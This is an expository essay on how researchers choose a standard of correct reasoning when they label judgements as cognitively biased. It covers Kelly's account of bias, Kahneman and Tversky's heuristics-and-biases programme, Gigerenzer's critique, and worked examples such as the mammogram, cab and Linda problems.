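# How a standard of correct reasoning is set when behaviour is labelled as cognitively biased

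## What it means to call a judgement biased

A cognitive bias is a regular, predictable error in how people judge or choose. Psychologists have described dozens since the early 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began heuristics-and-biases research, which studies mental shortcuts ("heuristics") through the errors they produce. For instance, people tend to forget how rare a disease is when they interpret a test for it, and to look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think.

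To report a bias, a researcher must compare what people said or did with what they should have said or done, and measure the difference. What they should have said or done is the standard, or benchmark, and it comes from logic, probability theory, the economist's theory of choice, or the facts. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued for half a century about which standard suits which task and what could justify it.

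### Systematic error and random error

The word "bias" entered English in the 1500s from the game of bowls. Ball makers weighted one side of the ball, usually with lead, so that it curved away from the straight path, as the philosopher Thomas Kelly explains in a book excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) builds a general account on the same idea. Kelly writes that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness", as quoted in Kishore's 2024 review of the book. For Kelly, the norm must be genuine, which rules out mere conventions and statistical averages. That matters for psychology because it allows most people to be biased at once, whereas the average person could never fall short of a standard set by average behaviour.

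Statisticians have a narrower definition, which applies to any procedure for estimating a quantity:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

The bias of a procedure is the difference between E[estimate], the average it would give over very many repetitions, and the true value. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 1.05 kg every time someone puts a one-kilogram bag of flour on it, while another scale shows anything from 0.9 to 1.1 kg and averages 1 kg. The first scale has a bias of 0.05 kg. The second has none, though many of its readings are further from the true weight than the first scale's. In *Bias vs. Variability*, a teaching slide from Montana State University, Hayes illustrates the same distinction with a biased archer, who keeps missing in the same direction, and a variable one, who scatters arrows around the target. One wrong answer therefore cannot show a bias. A researcher needs a pattern, either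 in many answers from one person or in many people's answers to one question.

The statistician's formula implies no criticism, so Kelly allows a second, non-pejorative sense of "biased" for things like coins and weather-forecasting methods. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this second sense. Kelly, replying to critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

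Random and systematic error are harder to separate in data than to define. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes a type of experiment, common in the 1960s, in which participants saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags. One bag held 60% red chips and 40% blue, and the other held the reverse. Participants then said how confident they were about which bag the chips came from. Starting from even odds, a sample with four more red chips than blue should bring a person to about 84% confidence in the mostly red bag. Participants moved in the right direction but not far enough, and researchers named the shortfall "conservatism". Later work found that the shortfall may come partly from purely random error in people's judgements rather than from a bias in how they weigh evidence, even though it has a constant direction.

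Kelly's definition covers some errors that few people would call biases. A person who always mispronounces a certain word, or always makes the same mistake in long division, departs systematically from a standard but does not seem biased. Kelly admits that these cases have some force. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a basketball referee who always calls one kind of foul by the name of another, equally often against both teams. This referee is consistently incompetent but favours neither team. Someone who habitually argues "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" is in a similar position. Kelly replies that the definition is an explication, a sharpened version of a loose concept that keeps the theoretically important part and may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer thinks that logical blunders are far from marginal cases.

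The reviewer is probably right about everyday English, but psychologists use "bias" in the wide sense that the reviewer finds strange. Hahn and Harris report that in heuristics-and-biases research the word means systematic deviation from the supposed norms of probability and expected utility theory, whether or not favouritism is involved. A habitual logical slip is the kind of error this research is meant to find.

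The reviewer's complaint about misleading evidence bears more directly on the choice of standard. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth fitted their belief to the evidence they had. They violated a norm of accuracy but not a norm of believing what the evidence supports. Kelly treats accuracy as a genuine norm and the reviewer does not, so the two disagree about whether such people count as biased, even though they agree about what those people saw and thought.

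Some philosophers would define bias without reference to a norm. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) sets out a functional account, which Johnson and Louise Antony defend, on which a bias is an assumption that goes beyond the evidence and narrows the conclusions a thinker has to consider. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above. That assumption lets people see shaded circles as bumps or hollows when the image on the retina fits either, and it usually serves them well. Kelly replies in the 2025 paper that many textbook cases of bias do not fit the description of ways of coping with inconclusive evidence well. The choice between the two accounts matters less here because Johnson grants that the functional account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones, and any such theory has to supply a standard. Johnson also observes that, on Kelly's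 account, many disputes over whether someone is biased are disputes over which norms are genuine.

### Errors that a ruler can settle

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. Measuring the lines with a ruler shows that the impression is wrong. In much of cognitive psychology, researchers can check answers just as directly. They can check whether a word was on the list that a participant studied, or whether the solution to an anagram uses the given letters.

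Answers in reasoning research mostly cannot be checked by direct measurement. Evans (2014), in *Rationality and the illusion of choice*, points out that experimenters need a normative theory before they can say that anyone has made an error, and that they borrow such theories from outside psychology, chiefly from mathematics, economics and philosophy. A borrowed theory may later be disputed. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind the triple by proposing triples of their own. The rule was "increasing in magnitude", but many participants formed a narrower guess and tried only triples that fitted it. Wason judged this irrational because the philosopher Karl Popper had taught that good scientists try to refute their hypotheses. Philosophers who favour a probabilistic view of science have since challenged Popper's teaching,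 and Evans adds that later work has discredited Wason's own reading of the results. The case for calling the same answers irrational is therefore much weaker now than it was in 1960.

Evans also distinguishes error from irrationality. Nobody calls a person irrational for seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal or for forgetting a word, and Evans sees no more reason to do so when someone gets a probability wrong. On this view, a standard is useful for measuring performance, and a poor score shows the limits of a cognitive mechanism. Calling a judgement biased therefore does not by itself mean calling the person irrational, although writers on the subject often treat the first as if it implied the second.

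The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses arithmetic to distinguish three easily confused kinds of theory. A descriptive theory explains how people actually add and multiply, including their mistakes. A normative theory supplies the standard for evaluating their answers, which for ordinary arithmetic is a set of axioms due to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. A prescriptive theory takes that standard as fixed and gives advice on how a particular kind of learner can meet it. Children and adults need different lessons, and a six-year-old should not start with Peano's axioms, but the same sums are correct for everyone. A finding of bias combines a descriptive claim about what people do with a normative claim about what they ought to do. Experiments can establish the descriptive claim, but whether they can have any bearing on the normative one is disputed.

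### The usual rules

Four rules serve as the standard in a large share of the experiments.

- Modus tollens, from logic: if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P.
- The conjunction rule, from probability theory: p(A and B) ≤ p(A).
- Bayes' theorem, also from probability theory: p(H|D) = p(H) p(D|H) / [p(H) p(D|H) + p(not-H) p(D|not-H)].
- Expected utility, from the theory of choice: V = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ), and the rational choice is the option with the highest V.

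Popper's advice to scientists applies modus tollens. If a theory predicts a result and the result does not occur, the theory is false. The conjunction rule says that "wet and windy" is never more probable than "wet", because a day cannot be both wet and windy without being wet. Bayes' theorem gives p(H|D), the confidence a person should have in a hypothesis H after learning a piece of data D. This depends on p(H), the confidence they had before.

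In the last formula, the xᵢ are the possible outcomes of an option, the pᵢ are their probabilities, and u(xᵢ) is the value of each outcome to the person choosing. A bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5 to someone who values each euro equally. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth nothing to that person, and preferring it to the first bet would violate the rule.

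### A positive test

A widely used problem shows what calling a judgement biased involves. Among women of forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, gives a positive result for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who do not. A woman in this group has a positive result. What is the probability that she has cancer?

With "cancer" as H and "positive result" as D, Bayes' theorem gives

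p(H|D) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078,

or about 7.8%. The reason is easier to see in whole numbers, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, show. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive as well. That makes 103 positive results, of which 8 come from women with cancer.

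The problem comes from Eddy's 1982 chapter on how physicians use mammograms, *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 95 of the 100 physicians Eddy asked put the probability between 70% and 80%, roughly ten times too high. This figure is less reliable than its fame suggests, because the study was informal and, as *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* notes, Eddy did not specify who the physicians were. The same work reports a 1978 experiment in which Casscells and colleagues put a similar question to 60 students and physicians. The most common answer, given by 27 of them, was 95%, while 11 gave the Bayesian answer of 2%.

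The errors are large and nearly all in one direction, so they look like bias by either Kelly's definition or the statistician's. But calling them bias means accepting 7.8% as the standard, which requires some decisions that the arithmetic doesn't settle.

Bayes' theorem is not in dispute, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but its application to this woman can be disputed. The calculation treats the 1% as her own probability of cancer before the test. Eddy's chapter was about women who already had a breast mass, and a physician with such a patient would start from a higher probability. With a starting probability of 10%, the same positive result gives 48%. Some statisticians also apply probabilities only to long series of events. For them, "8 in 103" describes a group of women, and no single patient has a 7.8% chance of cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found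 that some answers that violated Bayes' theorem used simple versions of methods from two rival schools of statistics, one founded by Ronald Fisher and the other by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. A participant can therefore break one accepted rule while following something close to another.

The physicians may have answered a different question from the one they were asked. Their estimates are suspiciously close to 80%, which is the probability of a positive result if the woman has cancer. Some may have confused the two probabilities, which would be an error of reasoning, while others may have misread an unfamiliar sentence, which is a lesser fault. In the 1978 experiment, the researchers never stated how often the test detects the disease, so participants had to assume a figure, and 2% is correct only for those who assumed one near 100%. Wording matters even when no information is missing.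 When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage presented such problems as counts of people instead of percentages, participants with no statistical training reached up to half of their answers by Bayesian reasoning. This result doesn't challenge the benchmark, because 7.8% is correct in both versions. But it is evidence against the conclusion that people have no capacity for Bayesian reasoning, and it is useful to prescriptive theory.

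Finally, the standard for an estimate depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to hold accurate beliefs, 75% is a bad answer. But Eddy's physicians had to decide whether to perform a biopsy, the removal of tissue for examination, and that decision also depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability of cancer, L the harm of leaving a cancer undetected and c the harm of a needless biopsy. By the expected utility rule, a biopsy is worth doing when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c. At p = 0.078, this holds whenever L is more than about twelve times c. A physician with those priorities orders the biopsy whether the estimate is 8% or 75%. Where the two harms are closer in size, the mistake leads to needless surgery, and Eddy concluded that errors of this kind threaten the quality of medical care. Judging how bad an error is therefore requires a loss function, a rule that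 assigns a harm to each possible error, which Bayes' theorem does not provide.

Anyone who calls the physicians' answer biased has therefore taken a position on which rule applies to the task and what gives that rule its authority. They have also taken a position on how the physicians understood the question, and on whether the answer was supposed to be consistent with the physicians' other beliefs, to be true, or to lead to a good outcome for the patient.

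## How Kahneman and Tversky chose their standard

Kahneman and Tversky took their standards from an earlier generation of psychologists, who had used the same rules to describe behaviour. As they recall in *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982), researchers in the two decades after the Second World War modelled risky choice with expected utility theory, changes of belief with Bayes' theorem, and perception with signal-detection theory. Signal-detection theory works out the best way of telling a faint signal from noise. The idea that people were nearly optimal decision-makers, or "intuitive statisticians", came much more from these theories than from the experimental results. The conservatism found in the coloured-chip experiments of this period did not overturn this view, because researchers could keep Bayes' theorem as a rough description of the mind and add a correction.

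Kahneman and Tversky kept the rules of probability as the standard for correct reasoning but rejected them as a description of how people reason. In a 1973 paper that Gigerenzer (1991) quotes, they wrote that "people do not appear to follow the calculus of chance" and rely on a few heuristics instead. Their 1974 article in *Science* discussed three. People judge how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype (representativeness) or how easily examples come to mind (availability). They also start from some number and stay too close to it (anchoring). Kahneman and Tversky thought these shortcuts were often useful but sometimes led to severe and systematic errors. Calling these judgments errors makes sense only if the calculus of chance remains the standard. Bayes' theorem, which researchers had used as a hypothesis about the mind, therefore became part of the standard for judging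 people's answers.

Their 1979 paper on prospect theory, in the economics journal *Econometrica*, did the same for choice. Under the theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they generally avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Kahneman and Tversky offered this as an alternative to expected utility for describing how people choose, but they did not mean it to replace expected utility as an account of how people should choose.

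Many people prefer €3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of €4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of €4,000 to a 25% chance of €3,000. Under expected utility theory, if u is the value a person puts on each sum, and winning nothing has a value of zero, the first preference means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000). No values of u satisfy both inequalities, so either the preferences are mistaken or the theory is the wrong standard for judging them.

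The French economist Maurice Allais had presented similar choices in the 1950s and concluded that expected utility theory should change. Kahneman rejected that conclusion in a February 2014 interview with the methodologist Catherine Herfeld, published in 2025 as *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman*. He recalled Tversky saying that Allais and others like him acted as lawyers for people, finding justifications for whatever they had done. He added that people deviated from the theory in so many ways that repairing it to fit one deviation would not be enough, and that its demands for consistency seemed "perfectly sensible". These reasons give the standard little support. The number of deviations is evidence that the theory describes behaviour poorly, but it doesn't show whether the people or the axioms are at fault. Gigerenzer (2018) argues that behavioural economics as a whole has treated departures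 from rational choice theory as flaws in the human mind rather than in the theory.

Tversky, a trained decision theorist, was more attached to utility theory as an ideal than Kahneman was. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, quote Kahneman as saying that Tversky had "an enormous respect for utility theory, much more than me". Kahneman thought his own lack of reverence had helped by making the theory's failures easier to see.

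### Facts, rules and axioms

Critics have called the programme's standard narrowly Bayesian. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) answer that their benchmarks were "eclectic and often objective". Most of the biases in their 1974 article did not concern the probability of a unique event, by their own count or by that of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Kahneman and Tversky counted twelve biases, two of which concerned such a probability. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, counted thirteen, five of which had an example about a unique event.

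Many of the studies compared estimates with a known fact. In one, some participants first considered whether the population of Turkey was greater than 5 million, and others whether it was less than 65 million. Their median guesses of the population were 17 million and 35 million respectively. Other studies relied on a rule. Participants estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimate for "ing" was nearly three times higher. Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the error was clear without counting any words. In studies of choice, such as the one with the €3,000, the standard was an axiom, with no fact to check.

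These benchmarks assume different objectives. An estimate of Turkey's population is supposed to be accurate. The two word-count estimates are supposed to be consistent with each other, which they could be even if both were far off. The axioms require a person's preferences to be consistent with one another but do not restrict what the person prefers. Kahneman and Tversky called all three kinds of failure errors, and rarely discussed whether a judgement could meet one objective and fail another. Test batteries for language models published in 2025 and 2026 reuse many of the same problems and their answer keys.

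The studies seldom told participants the consequences of a wrong answer. Many questions were hypothetical, and critics complained that the participants were casually motivated people filling in short questionnaires. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the errors persisted when other researchers offered substantial rewards. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that participants were not trying, but the consequences of an error also determine which answer is best. Someone unsure of Turkey's population should guess high, for example, if an underestimate would do more harm than an overestimate. Even when a reward was stated, it could favour a different answer from the one the researchers counted as correct. In one well-known experiment, participants read personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and gave the probability that each person was an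 engineer. The instructions, which the philosopher Peter Vranas (2000) reproduces in part in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, promised a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimates. The researchers scored the answers by whether they made proper use of the 30% and 70%.

The Turkey result does not depend on the missing payoff. Both groups answered the same question under the same conditions, so their typical answers should have matched whatever the penalty for each error. An experimenter who compares groups in this way can detect an influence on judgement without deciding which answer was best.

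### Errors of application and errors of comprehension

In the 1982 paper, Kahneman and Tversky identify errors by comparing people's answers with an established fact, or with "an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics". They do not say who has to accept the rule, though the paper's main distinction partly addresses this. People make an error of application when they know and accept a rule but fail to apply it, and an error of comprehension when they don't recognise that the rule they broke is valid.

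Their example comes from squash, where a game could run to 9 points or to 15. One of the pair asked many players which system gives the better player a greater chance of winning. Most said that it makes no difference, though all of them knew some statistics. They then heard the argument that an untypical result is less likely in a large sample than in a small one, so the better player should prefer the longer game. Nearly all accepted it at once and admitted their mistake. The effect is modest. A player with a 55% chance of winning each point has about a 66% chance of winning a game to 9 and about a 71% chance of winning a game to 15. The players understood that larger samples are more reliable but had not thought of a game as a sample.

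The researcher is in a strong position in such cases because the players broke a rule they accept. With an error of comprehension, the researcher has to defend the rule against someone who rejects it. But accepting a rule doesn't make it right. Kahneman and Tversky define an error of application as the violation of a *valid* rule that the person accepts, and they say little in their paper about what makes a rule valid.

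To find out whether people break the conjunction rule because they don't understand it or because they fail to apply it, Kahneman and Tversky asked them to accept or reject either a general statement of the rule or an argument about a particular case. Among students without statistical training, 81% accepted the general statement. Only 43% accepted an argument applying the rule to Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes "bank teller and active feminist" seem likelier than "bank teller". Among psychology graduate students, 83% accepted the argument. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that breaking the rule was an error of application, at least for the graduate students. By the same reasoning, they should have called it an error of comprehension for many of the others, or else admitted that the answer depends on how one asks. They came close to admitting this when they conceded that different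 tests of understanding may give different results.

Wason's four-card problem shows how unstable the classification can be. The cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and participants choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards are A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would refute the rule. Most people choose A and 4. Participants did little better on the same task after experimenters pointed out the inconsistencies in their answers, which looks like a failure of comprehension. Yet people who failed with the cards had no difficulty with a rule of the same form about sealed letters and five-cent stamps. It would be misleading to say either that they lack the logical rule or that they have it.

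Another difficulty with getting people to agree is that the questions can lead them to the answer. Asked whether a large or a small hospital more often has days when over 60% of the babies born are boys, most Stanford undergraduates did not give the right answer, which is the small one. Kahneman and Tversky imagine Socrates leading a student to it through a series of easy questions that each invite a yes, and they admit that no rule separates this kind of instruction from a fair test of intuition. Participants can also pick up hints from an experiment's design. When only the base rates varied across a set of problems, participants used them even where they were irrelevant. The squash players, for whom the paper gives no numbers, had also heard an argument from a psychologist who plainly believed it, so their quick agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

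Some correct rules meet resistance even after a good explanation. When two quantities are imperfectly related, the best prediction of one from the other lies closer to the average. If fathers' and sons' heights have the same average and spread, and a correlation of r, then

predicted height of son = average + r × (height of father − average).

If the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is 0.5, one should predict that the son of a father 10 cm above average will be 5 cm above average. Kahneman and Tversky defend this rule by arguing that, among all sons with the same predicted height, the mean and median actual heights should both equal the prediction. They then list reasons why the rule seems wrong. The predictions vary less than real heights do, so they cannot all come true. Predicting backwards from the son does not return the father's height. And sons seem to drift towards the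 average without a cause. Kahneman and Tversky treat these objections as sincere beliefs about prediction that cannot all be satisfied at once. Unusually, they argue for their standard here instead of only stating it. The argument still leaves out payoffs. For example, a tailor who can shorten trousers but not lengthen them should predict on the tall side.

In the same paper, Kahneman and Tversky also warn against treating reasonable answers as errors and against finding an excuse for every response. Participants normally expect an experimenter to be cooperative and to mention only what is relevant, so someone asked whether Turkey has more than 5 million people may reasonably infer that the true figure is not far from 5 million. If their estimate moves towards that number, the shift could be read as a mistake or as good use of a hint. Kahneman and Tversky accept that the hint could justify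 such answers, but they point out that estimates also moved towards numbers that participants had seen come from a random device, which no sensible person would take as a hint. They also admit that research, "our own included", had paid too little attention to conversation in experiments, and much of the later criticism of their standard starts from that admission.

### Do single events have correct probabilities?

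In 1996, after Gigerenzer had been criticising the programme for almost a decade, *Psychological Review* printed a reply from Kahneman and Tversky and a rejoinder from Gigerenzer. They disagreed partly about the meaning of probability. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can have about anything. Strict frequentists apply probabilities only to long series of events, so for them "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning. Gigerenzer complained that psychologists had imposed one side of this open dispute on their participants and then diagnosed illusions in those who failed to conform, though he did not insist that the frequentists were right.

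Kahneman and Tversky call this position "normative agnosticism" and find it too permissive. They argue that someone who assigns a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite has surely made a mistake. They add that the conjunction rule applies even without numbers, since most people regard the statement that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year as true, not meaningless. Gigerenzer answers that the example depends on context. If a patient is on the verge of death, a sensible listener may take the question as "this week, or the rest of the year?" and choose the week. Gigerenzer also finds it odd to defend a norm by appealing to the public's intuitions when the research is supposed to show that those intuitions break it. The appeal brings Kahneman and Tversky close to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who made untutored intuition the final judge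 of rationality. Kahneman had opposed Cohen's view in replies of 1981 and 1983.

Gigerenzer's objection to the appeal is good, but Kahneman and Tversky had better arguments. Most of their participants would rather bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Participants also broke the conjunction rule in a dice game with real payoffs. A bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" wins, and in some other cases too, so we can see that it is the better bet without a theory of probability. The bet also specifies what the participant stands to gain, which these experiments usually don't. Gigerenzer replied to the dice game result that people largely stop making the mistake when they judge frequencies. That is interesting, but it does not show that the participants in the dice game made no mistake.

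The same question arises in studies of confidence, which typically ask people to answer general-knowledge questions and state how sure they are of each answer. Of the answers they are 90% sure about, perhaps 75% are correct. Gigerenzer had argued that comparing confidence in one answer with a frequency over many is "comparing apples and oranges". But experimenters normally told participants to match their confidence to their expected accuracy, so here the standard was part of the task. Kahneman and Tversky add that a patient whose surgeon is 99% confident of a full recovery would be upset to learn that such forecasts come true only 75% of the time.

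Kahneman and Tversky also disagree with Gigerenzer about whether a group's answers can show an error that no individual made. When one group estimates how many of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and another estimates how many are feminist bank tellers, the second group gives higher numbers. Gigerenzer denies that this violates internal consistency, because nobody gave both answers. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a drug trial can show one drug to be better than another even though no patient took both. The comparison supports their claim that people are disposed to answer inconsistently, but it would not justify telling any one participant that their answer was wrong.

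Gigerenzer confirmed in correspondence that his claim was really about the burden of proof, and that there may well be norms for judging single events. Vranas denies that frequentism creates such a burden. He argues that frequencies and degrees of confidence are different things, and that degrees of confidence aren't meaningless just because frequencies require a long series. Even if nobody could put a number on their confidence, it would still be unreasonable to be highly confident of both a claim and its negation.

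Vranas then gives reasons, which the programme had mostly left out, for thinking that degrees of confidence ought to obey the laws of probability. One family of arguments shows that anyone whose preferences meet some simple conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Another shows that an opponent can offer people who break the laws a set of bets on which they are certain to lose. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that, on reasonable measures of accuracy, a person who breaks the laws could always have had confidences that were closer to the truth, however things turned out. For example, the speaker with 0.99 on both sides has one true claim and one false one, so the squared errors add up to 0.01² + 0.99² ≈ 0.98. With 0.5 on each side they would add up to 0.5, whichever claim is true. These arguments rest on different objectives (orderly preferences, safety from sure loss,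 accuracy), any of which a critic may reject, but the phrase "an accepted rule" doesn't specify an objective.

### Are the norms blind to content?

Gigerenzer also charged that the programme works in the wrong order. A practising statistician studies the problem, makes assumptions about it and then builds a model. According to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky began with a convenient rule and added a story afterwards, as if the story could not affect the right answer. He calls norms chosen this way "content-blind".

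The cab problem is the best example. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and in a test under similar conditions, with equal numbers of blue and green cabs, the witness named the right colour 80% of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the cab was blue as

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

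The calculation assumes that the witness was as reliable on the street as in the test. In 1983 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out that this is doubtful, because witnesses adjust to what they expect to see. Someone who knows that most cabs are green may say "blue" only when very sure, which makes the testimony stronger evidence than the test suggests. Gigerenzer reports in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (2001) that the right answer lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on what one assumes about the witness. A participant who answers 0.8, the most likely answer from someone who ignores the base rate, might therefore be correct. Tversky and Kahneman later changed the wording so that the test took place under the same circumstances as the accident, which removes part of the difficulty.

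Gigerenzer's 2001 paper also describes a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% probability of developing a sexual problem if they took Prozac. He meant that three to five patients in ten would develop one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Judging their beliefs against the psychiatrist's figure would have been pointless, because they thought it referred to something else. Words such as "probable" and "and" cause similar trouble because they have several legitimate meanings, and listeners use the content of a sentence to pick one.

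Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, accepts nearly all of Gigerenzer's criticism but denies that it affects the norms themselves. The rule against murder holds everywhere, but a judge who applied it without asking whether a killing was accidental would be applying it blindly. Similarly, the laws of probability can hold for every problem even if we must look at the details to tell whether a particular person has broken them. If participants took "probable" to mean "plausible", their answers did not express their degrees of confidence, which should still obey the conjunction rule. Vranas also notes that Gigerenzer never addressed the arguments for the laws of probability.

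This distinction settles much of the dispute. Nothing in the cab problem or the Prozac story counts against Bayes' theorem. But a finding of bias also depends on the assumptions used to get a number from the theorem, and the researchers had not justified theirs in the original cab problem. Gigerenzer is therefore right to criticise what the programme did, since it published numbers as correct answers, and Vranas is right to defend the rules behind it.

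Gigerenzer also accuses the programme of contradicting itself by treating the same thing as a norm in one experiment and a fallacy in another. Someone who doesn't expect a novice pilot's brilliant landing to be followed by a more ordinary one has committed the fallacy of ignoring regression to the average. But regression also makes accuracy less extreme than confidence, and researchers have called that pattern overconfidence. The two norms are compatible, since people who allowed for regression would state less extreme confidence and be better calibrated. The example casts more doubt on the diagnosis of bias than on the norm, because random error in people's ratings can produce the pattern without any bias. Gigerenzer also notes that the researchers fault participants for neglecting base rates and then analyse the data with significance tests, which ignore base rates. That is a double standard,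 but it doesn't show which of the two practices should change.

### Reasonableness

In the 2014 interview, Kahneman told Herfeld that rational choice theory equates rationality with coherence. He thought this standard was too demanding, because no finite mind could make all its beliefs and preferences consistent, and also too permissive, because people can behave foolishly and still count as rational. His example was the economist Gary Becker's theory of rational addiction, in which an addict weighs up the consequences and chooses the drug. Everything in the theory is evaluated from the moment of choice, so the addict's later regret is left out. *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman's 2011 book, makes the same point with a person who believes in ghosts and is perfectly rational as long as all their other beliefs are consistent with that one.

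Kahneman said in an interview that "We never changed our mind" about the appeal of expected utility as a normative theory. He thought consistency was psychologically impossible, but better to have. Later in the same interview, he called rationality as coherence "very largely irrelevant to human affairs", because it contains no idea of what is good for anyone, and said the real criterion for behaviour is reasonableness. Both statements can be true if consistency is a merit that other merits usually outweigh. But Kahneman also said that reasonableness is not consistent, or it would be the same as rationality. A choice can therefore be reasonable and still break an axiom, and he gave no rule for deciding whether to call such a choice biased.

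Kahneman admitted that reasonableness is "very poorly defined". For him, it includes society's norms about what is in people's interests and, to some extent, people's own ideas about their interests. Above all, it includes respect for the future self, since reasonable people act in ways they will later think good. By this standard, addiction may be rational, but it is reasonable only for someone close to death.

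Banerjee and Dold (2024), in *Kahneman's tryst with reasonableness*, welcome the idea but call it "a tease unfulfilled" because Kahneman never worked it out. They connect it with personal agency, the capacity to form one's own intentions and stand by them. They think public policy should improve the reasoning that comes before a choice, whereas many current policies use people's biases to steer them to a chosen outcome. They also note, as Kahneman had, that regret is mixed with hindsight and so cannot be the only test. A person who buys fire insurance for thirty years and never has a fire may regret the expense, even though the purchase was sensible. Kahneman's answer was that a decision is reasonable if it takes the uncertain future into account "in a sensible way". But "sensible" then needs its own standard, and the obvious candidate for weighing uncertain outcomes is expected utility.

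Economists may have less to give up than Kahneman supposed. Starmer and Sugden argue that many already use utility maximisation as a flexible way of modelling what might matter to a reasonable person, without believing that anyone's preferences obey the axioms. Reasonableness is a criterion for conduct, so it could replace the axioms in studies of choice, but it offers no new way to assess an estimate of Turkey's population.

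## Three ways a benchmark can be wrong for the task

Someone who fully accepts logic and probability theory can still dispute a finding of bias. *From is to ought, and back* (Crupi and Girotto, 2014) divides such a finding into four steps. The researcher picks a formal theory as the standard, translates the information participants had into its terms, translates their answers in the same way, and shows that the translated answers contradict the theory. A mistake at any step undoes the finding. Philosophers argue about the choice of theory, but Crupi and Girotto think this choice played hardly any part in the best-known disputes in reasoning research.

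Three famous findings have been challenged for different reasons. In the Linda problem, many participants may have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. In Wason's card task, a rule for gathering evidence may suit the problem better than the rule of logic the researchers applied. In a study of basketball players, the researchers compared streaks with an incorrect number.

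### What "probable" means in the Linda problem

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. At university she studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

The correct answer under the conjunction rule is "bank teller", but Kahneman and Tversky found that 86% of students without statistical training chose "feminist bank teller", as did half of a group of psychology graduate students. When the researchers put the two statements in a list of eight, over 80% of both groups made the error. The description of Linda causes the error, since almost everyone obeyed the rule when they learned only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*). Tversky and Kahneman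 attribute the error to representativeness, because adding feminism makes Linda fit the stereotype better even though it can only lower the probability.

That account assumes that participants took "probable" in the sense to which the conjunction rule applies, and the endorsement results don't settle whether they did. Most untrained students accepted the rule in general, but fewer than half accepted an argument that applied it to Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman worded the arguments differently, 65% preferred the one that appealed to Linda's resemblance to a feminist. Perhaps these students didn't see that the rule overrides resemblance. Or perhaps they thought "probable" meant something like "plausible", in which case they could accept the rule for mathematical probabilities and reject it for Linda without contradicting themselves.

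In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) examined what participants thought "probability" meant. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the problem to an imaginary foreigner who did not know the German word for "probability". The students produced 39 paraphrases of the word. "Possibility" was the most common and "conceivability" was also popular, but only seven of the 39 had a mathematical sense. Fifteen of the 18 students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

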